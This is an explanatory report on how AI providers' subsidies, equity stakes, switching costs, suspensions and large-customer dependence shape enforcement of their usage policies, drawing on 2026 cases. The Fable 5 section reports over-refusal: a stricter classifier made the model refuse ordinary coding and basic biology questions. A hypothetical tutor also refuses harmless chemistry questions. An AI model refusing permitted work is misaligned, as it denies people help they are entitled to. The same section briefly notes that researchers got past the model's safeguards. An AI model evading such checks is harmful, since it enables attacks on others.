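Model providers also put money into their customers, though far less than Amazon put into Anthropic. They give startups free credits, buy shares in some of them, and sell flat-rate subscriptions that can cost much less than the same use of the API. No provider publishes figures comparing how it treats subsidized customers and full-price ones. The best evidence comes from the first half of 2026, when Anthropic and Google stopped people from running outside software on discounted subscriptions.

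### Who gets credits, and on what conditions

A startup usually needs an investor to get the larger credits. Anthropic's *Claude Startups* offers up to $100,000 in additional API credits, which a company claims through its venture capital firm, though the current cohort is full. Amii, a Canadian AI institute, offers participants in its *Claude for Startups Program* up to $30,000. OpenAI doesn't publish an amount. It names five venture firms whose companies can get credits through its program, according to Fin's *AI credits for startups in 2026*.

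Cloud companies subsidize model use too. The founders' guide *Claude startup credits while the cohort is full* lists up to $150,000 in credits from Microsoft, which a startup can spend on OpenAI's models but not on Claude. Amazon's startup credits can pay for Claude on Bedrock.

The published conditions are mostly about a startup's age and funding. In 2024, OpenAI asked applicants for a business email address and a working website, and required them to be less than about seven years old and not to have raised a Series B round. None of these conditions concerned safety. Anthropic invites venture firms that back AI startups to become partners, and mentions no duty to check what those startups are building. Its program excludes some applicants because of sanctions and where they are based. OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026) take their definitions from the customer's main agreement, so a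 startup on credits appears to have the same safety duties as one that pays.

A venture firm studies a company before investing, and somebody there will know that the homework tutor is for fourteen-year-olds. But no published condition requires the firm to tell the provider.

Credits may still affect how much a provider can see. Anthropic's startup credits work only on its own API, where it can monitor requests, and not through cloud companies. Amazon's credits instead encourage startups to use models through its cloud. OpenAI also offers "usage tier upgrades" through venture firms, which let startups send more requests. In 2021, OpenAI looked closely at Project December only after its developer asked for a higher limit. A startup whose investor arranges the upgrade might never prompt such a review.

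### When the provider owns part of the customer

In May 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered every startup in the current class of Y Combinator, a program that funds and trains new companies, $2 million worth of OpenAI usage in exchange for shares in the startup. According to Bort's *Sam Altman makes ‘mic drop’ offer to every Y Combinator startup* (2026), the class had about 169 companies, and the size of each stake would depend on the startup's valuation at its first priced funding round. If all of them accepted, OpenAI would provide usage with a list price of about $338 million and own part of about 169 downstream customers.

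OpenAI already had stakes in some of its customers. The OpenAI Startup Fund, with nearly $300 million to invest, backed Harvey, which makes software for lawyers and uses OpenAI's models among others. The fund also invested early in the maker of Cursor, a coding tool. Ramzanali and Rajan argue that OpenAI now has an incentive to favor Harvey over other legal startups, and that no current law prevents this. American auditors, by contrast, may not own shares in the companies they audit.

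The earlier example of the tutoring company suggests how strong this incentive could be. With no stake in the company, a provider that counted future revenue would remove it once the chance of traceable harm passed 3.25%. Suppose instead that the provider owns 5% of the company, which investors value at $40 million, and that losing access to the model would halve that value. Removal would then cost the provider another $1 million, which raises the threshold to about 53%.

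That overstates the effect, because a scandal would also hurt the provider's shares in the startup. If a public scandal halved the startup's value, harm would cost the provider $3 million instead of $2 million, and the threshold would fall to about 36%, still eleven times as high as without the stake. But the stake also makes repairs more attractive. Ordering the filter from the earlier example would be worth about $22,000 to a provider with shares, compared with $14,000 to one without. A provider that owns shares should therefore be slower to remove a startup and quicker to make it fix its product.

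No documented case shows a provider overlooking or punishing a safety breach by a startup it partly owned, so there is no public evidence on whether ownership affects enforcement. Ownership could help a provider find breaches, because an investor can ask a founder questions that a supplier can't. OpenAI has not said whether its investment staff share what they learn with the people who enforce its policies.

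### Why agents ran on subscriptions

In early 2026, Claude's Pro plan cost $20 a month, and its two Max plans cost $100 and $200. Anthropic designed these plans for people who type questions or supervise a coding session. An agent, which is software that calls a model repeatedly to finish a task, can run all night and may resend much of its earlier work to the model at each step.

Suppose an agent takes 200 steps a day, and at each step it sends 40,000 tokens (pieces of words, the unit of billing) and gets back 2,000. Its daily total is 8 million tokens in and 400,000 out. In May 2026, Digital Applied (2026) listed the API price of Claude Opus 4.7 as $5 per million tokens in and $25 per million out. At those prices, the agent would cost $50 a day, or $1,500 a month. The largest Max plan would cover the same work for $200 a month if its limits allowed that much use. Anthropic charges less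 for repeated text, which might halve the API bill, but $750 is still nearly four times the price of the plan.

Real users reported similar sums. A commenter quoted by VentureBeat said it was easy to use more than $1,000 worth of Claude in a month of coding. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw*, an analyst wrote that his assistant cost $25 to $50 a day once he had to pay by usage.

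The gap between the two prices is not the same as the provider's loss, because the API price presumably includes a profit. If running the model costs half the API price (an invented figure), the accounts for two subscribers on the $200 plan look like this:

| Per month | Programmer | Overnight agent |
|---|---|---|
| Usage at API prices | $150 | $1,500 |
| Cost to the provider | $75 | $750 |
| Subscription fee | $200 | $200 |
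| Provider's profit or loss | +$125 | −$550 |

The provider needs more than four such programmers to pay for one agent. By blocking the agent, it would earn $750 if the owner moves to the API or save $550 if the owner cancels. Unlike a promising startup on credits, most people on a $200 plan will never be worth much more than $200 a month to the provider.

### Anthropic's block in January

OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, let people use their Claude subscriptions outside Anthropic's software. It used the subscriber's login and identified itself to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code, the company's coding tool. On January 9, 2026, Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar confirmed that the company had tightened its safeguards against software posing as Claude Code.

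Shihipar's reasons were technical. Outside tools caused bugs and odd patterns of use that Anthropic couldn't diagnose, he said, and users then blamed Claude. Anthropic's filters had also banned some accounts by mistake, which it was reversing. (Around the same time, for different reasons, it cut off staff at its rival xAI who used Claude through Cursor.)

Many developers thought the real reason for the block was cost. They compared the subscription to a buffet, and said that Claude Code limits how fast subscribers can use the model while outside tools remove that limit. David Heinemeier Hansson, creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, called the block "very customer hostile". Another developer thought Anthropic had been gentle, since it could have closed the accounts or billed their owners at API prices.

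OpenCode soon started selling its own $200 plan, which reportedly reached the models through an enterprise API. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that OpenCode also worked with OpenAI to let people use their ChatGPT subscriptions in OpenCode, and that OpenAI publicly supported such tools.

Anthropic's written rules became clear only after the block. In February, it changed its documentation to say that people could not use subscription logins in any other product. Engineer's Codex's *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained* reports that after an outcry, the company said nothing was changing. Disguising one program as another was questionable under any wording, but a developer who wanted to follow the rules could reasonably have been confused.

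### Google and OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can read files and run commands on its owner's computer. Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot and renamed it after a dispute with Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that by early February it had more than 145,000 stars, a rough measure of popularity, on the code-sharing site GitHub. In mid-February Steinberger joined OpenAI, and OpenClaw stayed open source under a foundation.

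About a week later, Google cut off people who had connected OpenClaw to Antigravity, its coding platform. Some of them paid $250 a month. Varun Mohan, who runs Antigravity, said that "malicious usage" had badly slowed the service for others and that Google had limited capacity. He acknowledged that some of them hadn't known they were breaking the terms. Users said they had received no warning, and several claimed to have lost their whole Google accounts. Google told VentureBeat that it had blocked only their access to Antigravity.

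Tech Digest reported that Steinberger called Google's action "draconian" and contrasted it with Anthropic's more cooperative approach. Users in a Google developer forum thread titled *Account Restricted Without WARNING* argued over whether the terms had always banned outside tools. One said OpenClaw had fallen back on his Antigravity login without his knowledge. By the end of February, Google was automatically restoring all the affected accounts, but it kept the rule, and its terms now give OpenClaw as an example of a violation.

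Anthropic also told subscribers, with about a day's notice, that from April 4 their plans would no longer cover OpenClaw and similar tools, though they could keep using them by paying for the extra usage. It said that its subscriptions weren't built for how these tools operate and that it had to prioritize its own products. It offered subscribers a one-time credit worth a month's subscription.

The Next Web (2026) reported that costs would rise by up to 50 times. An increase that large is plausible only for someone on a cheap plan, such as a $20 subscriber whose agent used $1,000 worth of Claude. Steinberger called Anthropic's decision a betrayal of open-source developers. He also noted that Anthropic had recently added features like OpenClaw's to its own agent, and accused the company of copying them before locking OpenClaw out.

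On April 10, Anthropic suspended Steinberger's own account for "suspicious" activity. Rathod reports in *Platform Risk in AI* that by then Steinberger was paying for the API, as the new policy required, and used Claude only to test OpenClaw. Anthropic restored the account within hours, after his complaint spread widely online, and an engineer said the company had never banned anyone for using OpenClaw. An automatic filter may have made a mistake, and most customers in that situation can't get a quick answer by posting about it.

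### How Anthropic backed down

In May, Anthropic announced a compromise. From June 15, subscribers would get a separate monthly credit of $20, $100 or $200 for outside tools, depending on their plan, as the code editor company Zed explained to its users. Usage would count against the credit at full API prices. The agent in the example would have used up the $200 credit in four days.

Subscribers complained again, and some said they were moving to OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of Codex. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) attributed Anthropic's stricter approach to its shortage of computing power and its popularity with programmers, who use agents the most.

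Anthropic paused the change on June 15. According to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), usage in outside apps still counts against ordinary subscription limits. Competition from OpenAI may have forced the pause, though Anthropic hasn't said so.

Anthropic has since moved some of the subsidy to the API. In October it began adding monthly API credits to its more expensive plans, and it now lists $100 for Max and $200 for Ultra, a newer plan. These credits don't cover outside apps that bill a subscriber's account. Forrester predicted in *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* that subsidized usage would not survive public investors' scrutiny.

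The current rules are stricter for companies than for individuals. Anthropic bars developers from offering a Claude subscription login in their own apps or sending their users' requests through a subscription. It says it may enforce this without notice. A company may include an unmodified copy of Claude Code in its product if each user signs in and pays separately. The homework tutor could not meet that condition, because it sends students' questions through its own software and pays for the answers itself.

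### A rule about price

These were commercial rules. Anthropic let people keep running OpenClaw if they paid more, and a higher price doesn't make an agent less dangerous. Google also described its problem as one of capacity. Neither company cited safety, although China's industry ministry had already warned about badly configured copies of OpenClaw and a safety argument might have alarmed other customers less.

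The rules do have a small safety benefit. If the founder of the tutoring company ran the whole product on her own $200 plan, the students' questions would look to Anthropic as though one adult had typed them. She would also avoid the API contract, which imposes duties toward minors. Neither company gave this as a reason for the rules, and most of the people they blocked were programmers running agents for themselves.

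A discount seems to make a provider stricter when computing power is short, and more lenient when it wants to attract customers. OpenAI and Anthropic both sold flat-rate plans, but OpenAI welcomed the same tools that Anthropic blocked. OpenAI was trying to win programmers from Anthropic, which had more demand than it could serve. Rivalry may also have mattered, since Anthropic and Google both sell their own agents and OpenClaw's creator had gone to work for OpenAI.

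Enforcement was also unusually easy. A provider can spot an overnight agent from how often it calls the model and how it identifies itself, without reading what the user wrote. OpenAI had no such simple signal for Kumma, FoloToy's teddy bear. Anthropic and Google might have acted more slowly if staff had needed to read the traffic.

It remains unknown whether subsidies affect how providers enforce safety rules. No published report of a safety suspension indicates whether the customer was using free credits, and Anthropic doesn't break down its totals for banned accounts by how customers pay. A provider could answer much of this question by publishing how often it warns, suspends and reinstates startups on credits, compared with paying startups that committed the same kind of breach.

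## Does being unable to switch make a startup follow the rules?

Free credits tie a startup to a provider until they run out, but the work of making its product run well on one model ties it there for longer. A startup that would struggle to redo that work has a strong reason to keep its provider satisfied, while one that can redo it easily may look for a provider with fewer rules.

### What a move costs

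The company made many small corrections to the homework tutor's hidden instructions because the model kept giving away answers or misreading students' handwriting. A different model will make different mistakes, so if the company switches, it has to rewrite the instructions and rerun all its tests.

Switching models takes longer than most people expect. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports on an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the previous year, 47% of their companies had replaced the model inside a working product. Of those companies, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36% needed more than a month. Only 13% found the switch almost effortless.

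In 45% of the swaps, performance also fell and the company had to rework the product, or it went back to the old model. The survey asked about changing models, not providers, so some of these companies had presumably only moved to a newer model from the same provider. Leaving a provider is probably harder.

A company that has fine-tuned a model, or trained it further on its own examples, loses that work when it leaves the provider. A PayPal executive told VentureBeat that the company decided to do less fine-tuning partly for this reason.

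Products that let a model use tools, such as a calculator or a search engine, also need some rewriting when they switch providers, because providers format tool requests differently. According to *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), a shared standard called MCP has reduced this work, but storing users' histories or documents with a provider makes leaving harder. Switching can be difficult even with open models. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that two hosts of the same open model can differ in protocol, speed and the amount of text they accept.

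Losing cached text adds little to the cost of switching providers. A provider charges less for text it has recently processed, and a new provider has processed none of it. In *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that continuing a 10,000-token conversation at a new provider cost about 13 times as much as continuing it at the old one. But at $5 per million tokens, processing that conversation at the new provider costs five cents. The tutoring company could move a thousand unfinished conversations for $50, and the new provider's cache would cover them from then on.

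Committed spending can add much more to the cost of switching. A startup that leaves gives up its unused credits, and a larger customer with a minimum spending commitment may have to pay two providers until its contract ends.

### Several suppliers, one main one

Most large companies already buy from more than one AI company. In IBM Institute for Business Value's *The calculus of AI sovereignty*, a survey of 1,000 executives, 45% reported two or three AI vendors and 28% reported four or more. Yet 71% said it would be difficult to switch their main vendor or model. Reducing risk ranked last among the reasons companies had several vendors, behind causes such as departments buying separately. A company can therefore have two vendors without a backup for either, for example when its marketing team uses one model and its engineers use another.

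IBM sells products meant to reduce this dependence, so it has a reason to make the problem look serious. But other surveys also suggest that companies with several vendors build mainly on one. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reported that 52 of the 75 companies using OpenAI's agent-building tools relied mainly on them, compared with 17 of the 45 using Anthropic's equivalent. If these small samples are representative, losing access would disrupt a larger share of OpenAI's agent customers than of Anthropic's.

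Switching is easiest on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one API. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) looked at four popular apps there and found that each used a mix of models. But when Anthropic released a new version of Claude, it took usage mainly from the previous version, not from competitors.

Customers do leave when the savings are large enough. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a report that the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, a Chinese open model, to save several million dollars. Closed models handled roughly 80% of OpenRouter's traffic in mid-2025, and by July 2026 the closed models of the four leading American companies handled 23%. The drop is too large to dismiss, even though the two figures cover different sets of models and OpenRouter attracts developers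 who like to switch.

### Leaving slowly and losing access overnight

A startup that can switch providers can still fear a cutoff, because a planned switch is much less disruptive than losing access overnight.

The earlier example put the tutoring company's loss from a cutoff at $150,000. Suppose that moving to another model takes five weeks and $30,000 of engineering, and that the company has $24,000 a week in sales. If the provider cuts it off without notice, the company pays for the engineering and loses $120,000 in sales. If it plans the move, it pays only the $30,000, because the old model keeps running until the new one is ready.

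Now the provider orders the company to add the $20,000 safeguards. Obeying is cheaper than leaving, so the company obeys. But if better tools cut the time needed to move to two weeks and the cost to $10,000, the company would save money by switching to a provider that didn't require the safeguards. It would still have reason to fear a sudden suspension, which would cost it $58,000.

A provider that gives a warning and a deadline also gives the startup time to leave. Anthropic allows 30 days to correct a material breach, which would be too short for many companies to switch, judging by the 36% of swaps that took more than a month. A startup that can move within the 30 days has much less reason to comply.

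Whether a startup can switch matters most for rules on which providers disagree. A startup that sexualizes minors will break every major provider's policy. One that objects to a rule about political campaigning, or to a required notice, has a better chance of finding a provider without it.

### Where the harm goes

When a startup leaves a provider, the effect on its users depends on the new model. Suppose a provider bans 100 equally harmful products, and 60 of them reopen on models with weaker safeguards, where each does one and a half times as much harm as before. Those 60 products now do 90% of the original harm, so the ban has prevented only 10%. If each did twice as much harm as before, the ban would have increased total harm by 20%.

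No public study seems to follow banned startups to their next model. The closest evidence concerns roleplay, in which users talk to fictional characters, sometimes sexually. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that roleplay made up about 52% of open-model use. Closed models' share of all roleplay fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% late that year.

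Aubakirova and colleagues, who work at OpenRouter and the venture firm a16z, think lighter content filters are part of the appeal of open models. That is plausible, but open models are also cheaper and were improving quickly in 2025. Most roleplay is harmless. The categories come from a small sample of prompts whose senders had agreed to share them, so the most sensitive conversations may be missing.

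The cases show more directly that some companies can replace a provider that drops them. FoloToy's bear could already run on a Mistral model when OpenAI suspended the company, and most of the websites that Amazon and Cloudflare dropped found another host. A startup that runs an open model on its own servers is even less dependent, because no provider can read its traffic or cut it off. But a toy maker can't get around Amazon's removal of chatbot toys from its store by switching models, because the removal applies whichever model a toy uses.

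Bans still do some good even when products come back. Moving to another provider takes time and money, and some founders will give up or decide that adding a filter is easier. But a provider that counts only the accounts it has closed will overestimate how much harm it has prevented.

### The June 2026 suspension

In June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to its two newest models, though they had broken no rules. On June 9, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of security partners. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)).

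Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could find the same flaws.

Security teams lost a tool they used to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Within two days, more than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). In Europe, Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, said that almost nobody had taken the possibility of an American cutoff seriously and that companies had no ready alternative (Birchall, *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*, 2026).

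Access came back in stages:

- **June 26.** The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organizations, more than 100 of them according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.
- **June 30.** The government lifts the controls on both models.
- **July 1.** Fable 5 returns on Anthropic's own services. Customers who buy it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft have to wait a little longer.

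The damage was probably smaller than the alarm suggests. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few products can have depended on it. Anthropic's older models kept working, so a developer could go back to Claude Opus 4.8 and accept somewhat worse results. Losing a whole provider would be much worse. In IBM's survey, 81% of executives expected a seven-day outage at their main vendor to have severe or critical effects.

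Fable 5 was also stricter when it returned. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company acknowledged that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Opus 4.8 would answer those requests instead. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users soon complained that Fable 5 had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions.

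Anthropic was in much the same position as a startup that depends on one provider, because it couldn't move to another government. To get its product back, it accepted a safeguard that blocked legitimate work, although it thought the original complaint was minor. This is the clearest documented case of a suspension making a company more cautious than it believed necessary.

### Suspended by mistake

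On April 17, 2026, employees at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, lost more than 60 Claude accounts at once. Anthropic's email cited a usage policy violation but didn't name the rule, and Belo could appeal only through a Google form. Patricio Molina, a Belo executive, complained on X. Anthropic restored the accounts after 15 hours, and the only apparent explanation was a false alarm (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude*, 2026). NDTV reported that until then, staff couldn't use their saved conversations or the connections they had built to other software.

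The agricultural technology company that complained the same month had about 70 accounts suspended. It had heard nothing after a day and a half, and its post doesn't include the outcome, so the suspensions may not have been a mistake.

| Case | What stopped | Time without access |
|---|---|---|
| Belo, April 2026 | More than 60 staff accounts | 15 hours |
| Agricultural company, April 2026 | About 70 staff accounts | At least a day and a half |
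| OpenClaw's creator, April 2026 | One developer's account | Hours |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | One model, for all customers | Almost three weeks |

These cases are weak evidence of the typical wait, because Belo and OpenClaw's creator got their accounts back after their complaints had spread online. Tom's Hardware reported that other users, on X and elsewhere, claimed to have been filling in the same form for months without success. Anthropic publishes the number of appeals and reversals but not how long appeals take.

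The two companies also lost accounts that their employees used, not access for a product they sold. *Anthropic bans orgs without warning* reports that the agricultural company's API keys kept working, so a product built on them would have stayed online. A mistaken suspension of the tutoring company's API account would hurt it far more than the loss of employee accounts hurt these two companies.

The employee who wrote the post said that banning without warning "makes every move dangerous". A startup that feels this way might refuse more questions than the policy requires. Suppose refusing every question about acids, fertilizer or explosives would reduce the tutoring startup's chance of a mistaken suspension by three percentage points but cost it $3,000 in lost subscriptions. If a suspension would force it to move to another provider at a cost of $150,000, the refusals would save it $4,500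 on average, which is more than they cost. But they would make the tutor worse for chemistry students without making anyone safer.

If the provider corrected its mistake in 15 hours, as at Belo, the company would lose only about $2,000 in sales. Refusing the questions would then save it only about $60, so it would answer them. Faster appeals should therefore make startups less over-cautious without weakening any safety rule. Nobody has measured whether many startups refuse harmless questions out of fear.

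A provider has less reason to improve its appeals process if customers can't leave. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models a similar problem, in which switching costs limit how customers can respond to a vendor's failings, so the vendor faces no pressure to fix them.

Mistaken suspensions may also weaken enforcement in the long run. They give careful startups a reason to pay for a second provider, which is the lesson Molina drew. A backup lets a startup survive a mistaken suspension, but it also gives the startup less reason to fear a deserved one. In IBM's survey, 72% of executives said they would accept 20% higher costs to keep several vendors.

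### What European law gives customers who leave

Since September 2025, cloud customers in the EU have had a right to switch providers on two months' notice and to move their data and other digital assets within 30 days. From January 2027, the old provider can't charge them for the move. The rules define a covered service broadly, but no court or regulator has ruled on whether they cover access to an AI model through an API, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026).

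Even if the rules applied, they would save the tutoring company little. It already has a copy of its hidden instructions, and it pays its own engineers to rewrite them, not its old provider. The rules would help more if the company had stored years of students' work with the provider.

The switching rules also apply only when the customer decides to leave. They didn't require OpenAI to give any notice when it announced in August 2026 that it would stop supplying the coding tool Cursor, which had other models to offer. OpenAI gave about two and a half months' notice because that was the maximum its contract allowed. The tutoring company's contract with Anthropic would give it only 30 days, and a suspension could begin at once.

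## Do customers who bring in more revenue get easier treatment?

OpenAI gave Cursor more notice than the tutoring company could expect from Anthropic, and Cursor was also a far larger customer. A provider may give large customers other advantages, such as more patience after a breach. Its patience probably depends on customer concentration, the share of its revenue that comes from its few largest customers.

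### How much Anthropic depends on a few customers

The best figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public, and its earlier draft and later amendment. American accounting rules require a company to disclose when a single customer brings in 10% or more of its revenue, but it doesn't have to name the customer.

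Two customers together accounted for nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue of almost $4.6 billion in 2025, according to a Reuters report on the draft, as summarized in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). Each accounted for 12%, according to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026). Zynga accounted for about the same share of Facebook's revenue in 2011. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer accounted for more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue, and the top five together made up about a quarter, according to *Anthropic*, Sacra's profile of the company for investors.

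| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Largest customers' share | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | Two customers, 24% | $1.1 billion |
| January–September 2026 | $33.2 billion | Five customers, about 25% | $8.3 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | Five customers, about 21% | $3.6 billion |

If the same five customers led throughout 2026, their share of Anthropic's revenue fell from about 29% in the first half of the year to 21% in the third quarter. Anthropic was becoming less dependent on any one of them, but its largest customers were paying more than before. The two largest customers of 2025 paid about $550 million each that year, while the top five of 2026 paid an average of $1.7 billion each in the first nine months.

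Both the dollar amount and the share of revenue could affect enforcement. Under the removal rule, a provider compares lost profit with expected harm in dollars, so a customer worth $1.7 billion has more protection than one worth $550 million. But a provider that loses 12% of its revenue may have to explain the loss to its investors, while one that loses 5% can carry on much as before. A larger provider also has a more valuable reputation to protect, which gives it a reason to enforce more strictly.

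In 2025, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $4 billion, *The Information* estimated that the company's top two customers brought in $1.2 billion of that. Anthropic has not named them, but some investors guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two coding tools. If the investors were right, both customers could have steered their users away from Claude, because both tools also offer other companies' models.

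Most of Anthropic's large customers could leave quickly. Many contracts let them cut or stop their use with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic has been offering enterprise customers lower prices if they commit to minimum spending over several years. At the end of September, customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases, less than Anthropic's revenue in the previous three months.

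Anthropic can't cut its own costs as easily. Kahn reported that it had committed to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, much of which it must pay for even if customers don't use it. Suppose a customer pays $100 million a year and uses $50 million worth of computing. Removing that customer would cost Anthropic $50 million a year if it could cancel the computing, but the full $100 million if it could neither cancel the computing nor sell it to someone else.

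For much of 2026, Anthropic could probably have removed a customer without losing much revenue. Demand was so high that it bought about $5 billion of expensive short-term computing in the third quarter, according to Sacra. Removing a customer during a shortage costs the provider little because it frees capacity for others. A provider could therefore enforce its policies strictly when computing is scarce and more leniently a year later, if it has paid for more computing than it can sell.

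### Revenue from customers who broke the rules

Anthropic also told investors it estimated that customers who violated its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reported that the estimate covers revenue from before Anthropic limited or ended the customers' access. Anthropic records revenue as it provides the service, so it can earn money from a customer for weeks before it discovers a breach. In August and September, it expanded its systems for finding violations, and it expects the share to shrink. It also warned that some customers might return under new accounts and that its estimate could change as it discovers activity it had missed.

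A provider earning $2 billion from rule-breakers had a large financial reason not to enforce its rules. Anthropic nonetheless tightened enforcement just before it sold shares, when strong growth was especially valuable. This is some evidence against the idea that a provider protects revenue above all. But removing customers cost less than usual because computing was scarce, and a company about to go public also has reason to fix problems that investors might later discover.

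Anthropic's estimate that flagged customers accounted for 5% to 7% of revenue doesn't separate violations of safety rules from violations of commercial ones. A customer that resold access without permission would count the same as one that used Claude for fraud. Anthropic also didn't forecast how much of this revenue it would lose (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue*, 2026).

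The estimate also doesn't show whether the rule-breakers were large customers. Sacra reported that just over 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, for a total of $26.1 billion, or an average of about $2.2 million. Some 40 million smaller customers brought in an average of about $230. At those averages, $2 billion of revenue could have come from about 900 large customers or almost nine million small ones.

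Anthropic's count of banned accounts doesn't settle this either. The company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months (Anthropic, *System Trust and Reporting*, 2026). The total again doesn't separate companies from individuals. If Anthropic knowingly let a valuable customer continue after a breach, the count would not include that customer. Its payments might also be missing from the estimate, which covers customers whose access Anthropic limited or ended.

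### Privacy terms that reduce monitoring

Some differences in treatment are easier to document because providers offer them openly, such as discounts for committed spending. These discounts don't relax any safety rule. Terms that limit what the provider can store or read have more effect on enforcement.

In 2025, OpenAI offered two such arrangements to API customers it had approved in advance. Under "modified abuse monitoring", it excluded the customer's text from its usual 30-day logs. Zero data retention did the same and also turned off features that needed stored conversations. OpenAI still scanned uploaded images for child sexual abuse and could keep a suspicious image for review. Anthropic's version of zero data retention let it keep the results of its safety classifiers but generally not the text that triggered them.

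These customers still had to follow the usage policy, and classifiers could still check requests as they came in, but the provider could no longer review requests afterward. If a parent complained that the homework tutor had given her daughter dangerous dieting advice, the provider's staff would have to ask the tutoring company, which has an interest in the answer, what happened.

Customers can have good reasons to want these terms. A hospital may not want a provider's staff to read patients' records, and a law firm has a duty to protect its clients' secrets. Stored text can also leak, or become evidence in someone else's lawsuit. In 2025, a judge in *The New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect API customers with zero data retention.

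The tutoring company could make the same case, since its logs contain the mistakes and worries of fourteen-year-olds. But it would need a provider's approval, which a hospital chain with lawyers and its own sales contact would probably get more easily. OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish a spending minimum for these arrangements, so a small company with sensitive data might also qualify.

Microsoft tied one privilege more closely to a customer's status. Any Azure customer could apply to stop Microsoft's staff from reviewing the prompts that its filters flagged. But in 2025, only "managed" customers, who have their own account team at Microsoft, could apply for full control over the filters, which let them turn some off for an approved purpose. A company of eleven people is unlikely to have an account team, so Microsoft's published policy gives large customers an advantage that affects safety.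 This control also has legitimate uses, such as content moderation, which needs a model that will read abusive messages without blocking them.

Providers can have trouble watching customers of any size. In 2025, customers bought 47% of Anthropic's services by revenue through cloud companies' marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023, 程 reported. If Anthropic misses breaches there, it is because of how it sells its models. A large customer that breaks a rule on Amazon's cloud may escape enforcement only because of Amazon's privacy terms.

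### Exceptions to the policy itself

Providers also let selected customers do things they forbid others to do. In 2024, Anthropic published an exception that let certain government agencies use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence if they had legal authority to do so. It kept its bans on uses such as designing weapons and spreading disinformation. Anthropic said it would consider factors such as an agency's legal powers and oversight before granting the exception, and it did not list revenue among them.

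The company's restricted models work similarly. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only through cybersecurity and life sciences programs, according to Sacra. Security teams need help finding flaws, but an ordinary customer could use the same help to attack someone. Anthropic presumably prefers established organizations that it can identify and hold responsible, and these tend to be large. A small security firm with equally good intentions might get only Fable.

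The difference in treatment may be sensible because Anthropic knows more about one of the firms, even though it looks like favoritism if we compare only what the two are allowed to do. To show that money mattered, we would need to compare two applicants with similar safeguards and different budgets, and see whether Anthropic accepted only the richer one. No published case allows that comparison.

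Some buyers use their bargaining power to obtain exceptions, as Israel reportedly did for Project Nimbus. In 2026, the US Department of Defense demanded similar terms from Anthropic.

### Anthropic's dispute with the defense department

Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. It loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, according to the court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). These safety rules barred the department from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans".

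In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him until February 27 to accept. Anthropic refused a day before the deadline. It said that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position.

As punishment, the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. On March 3, Hegseth formally declared that Claude posed a significant supply-chain risk, a label that Anthropic said the government had never publicly applied to an American company. Three days later, his department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

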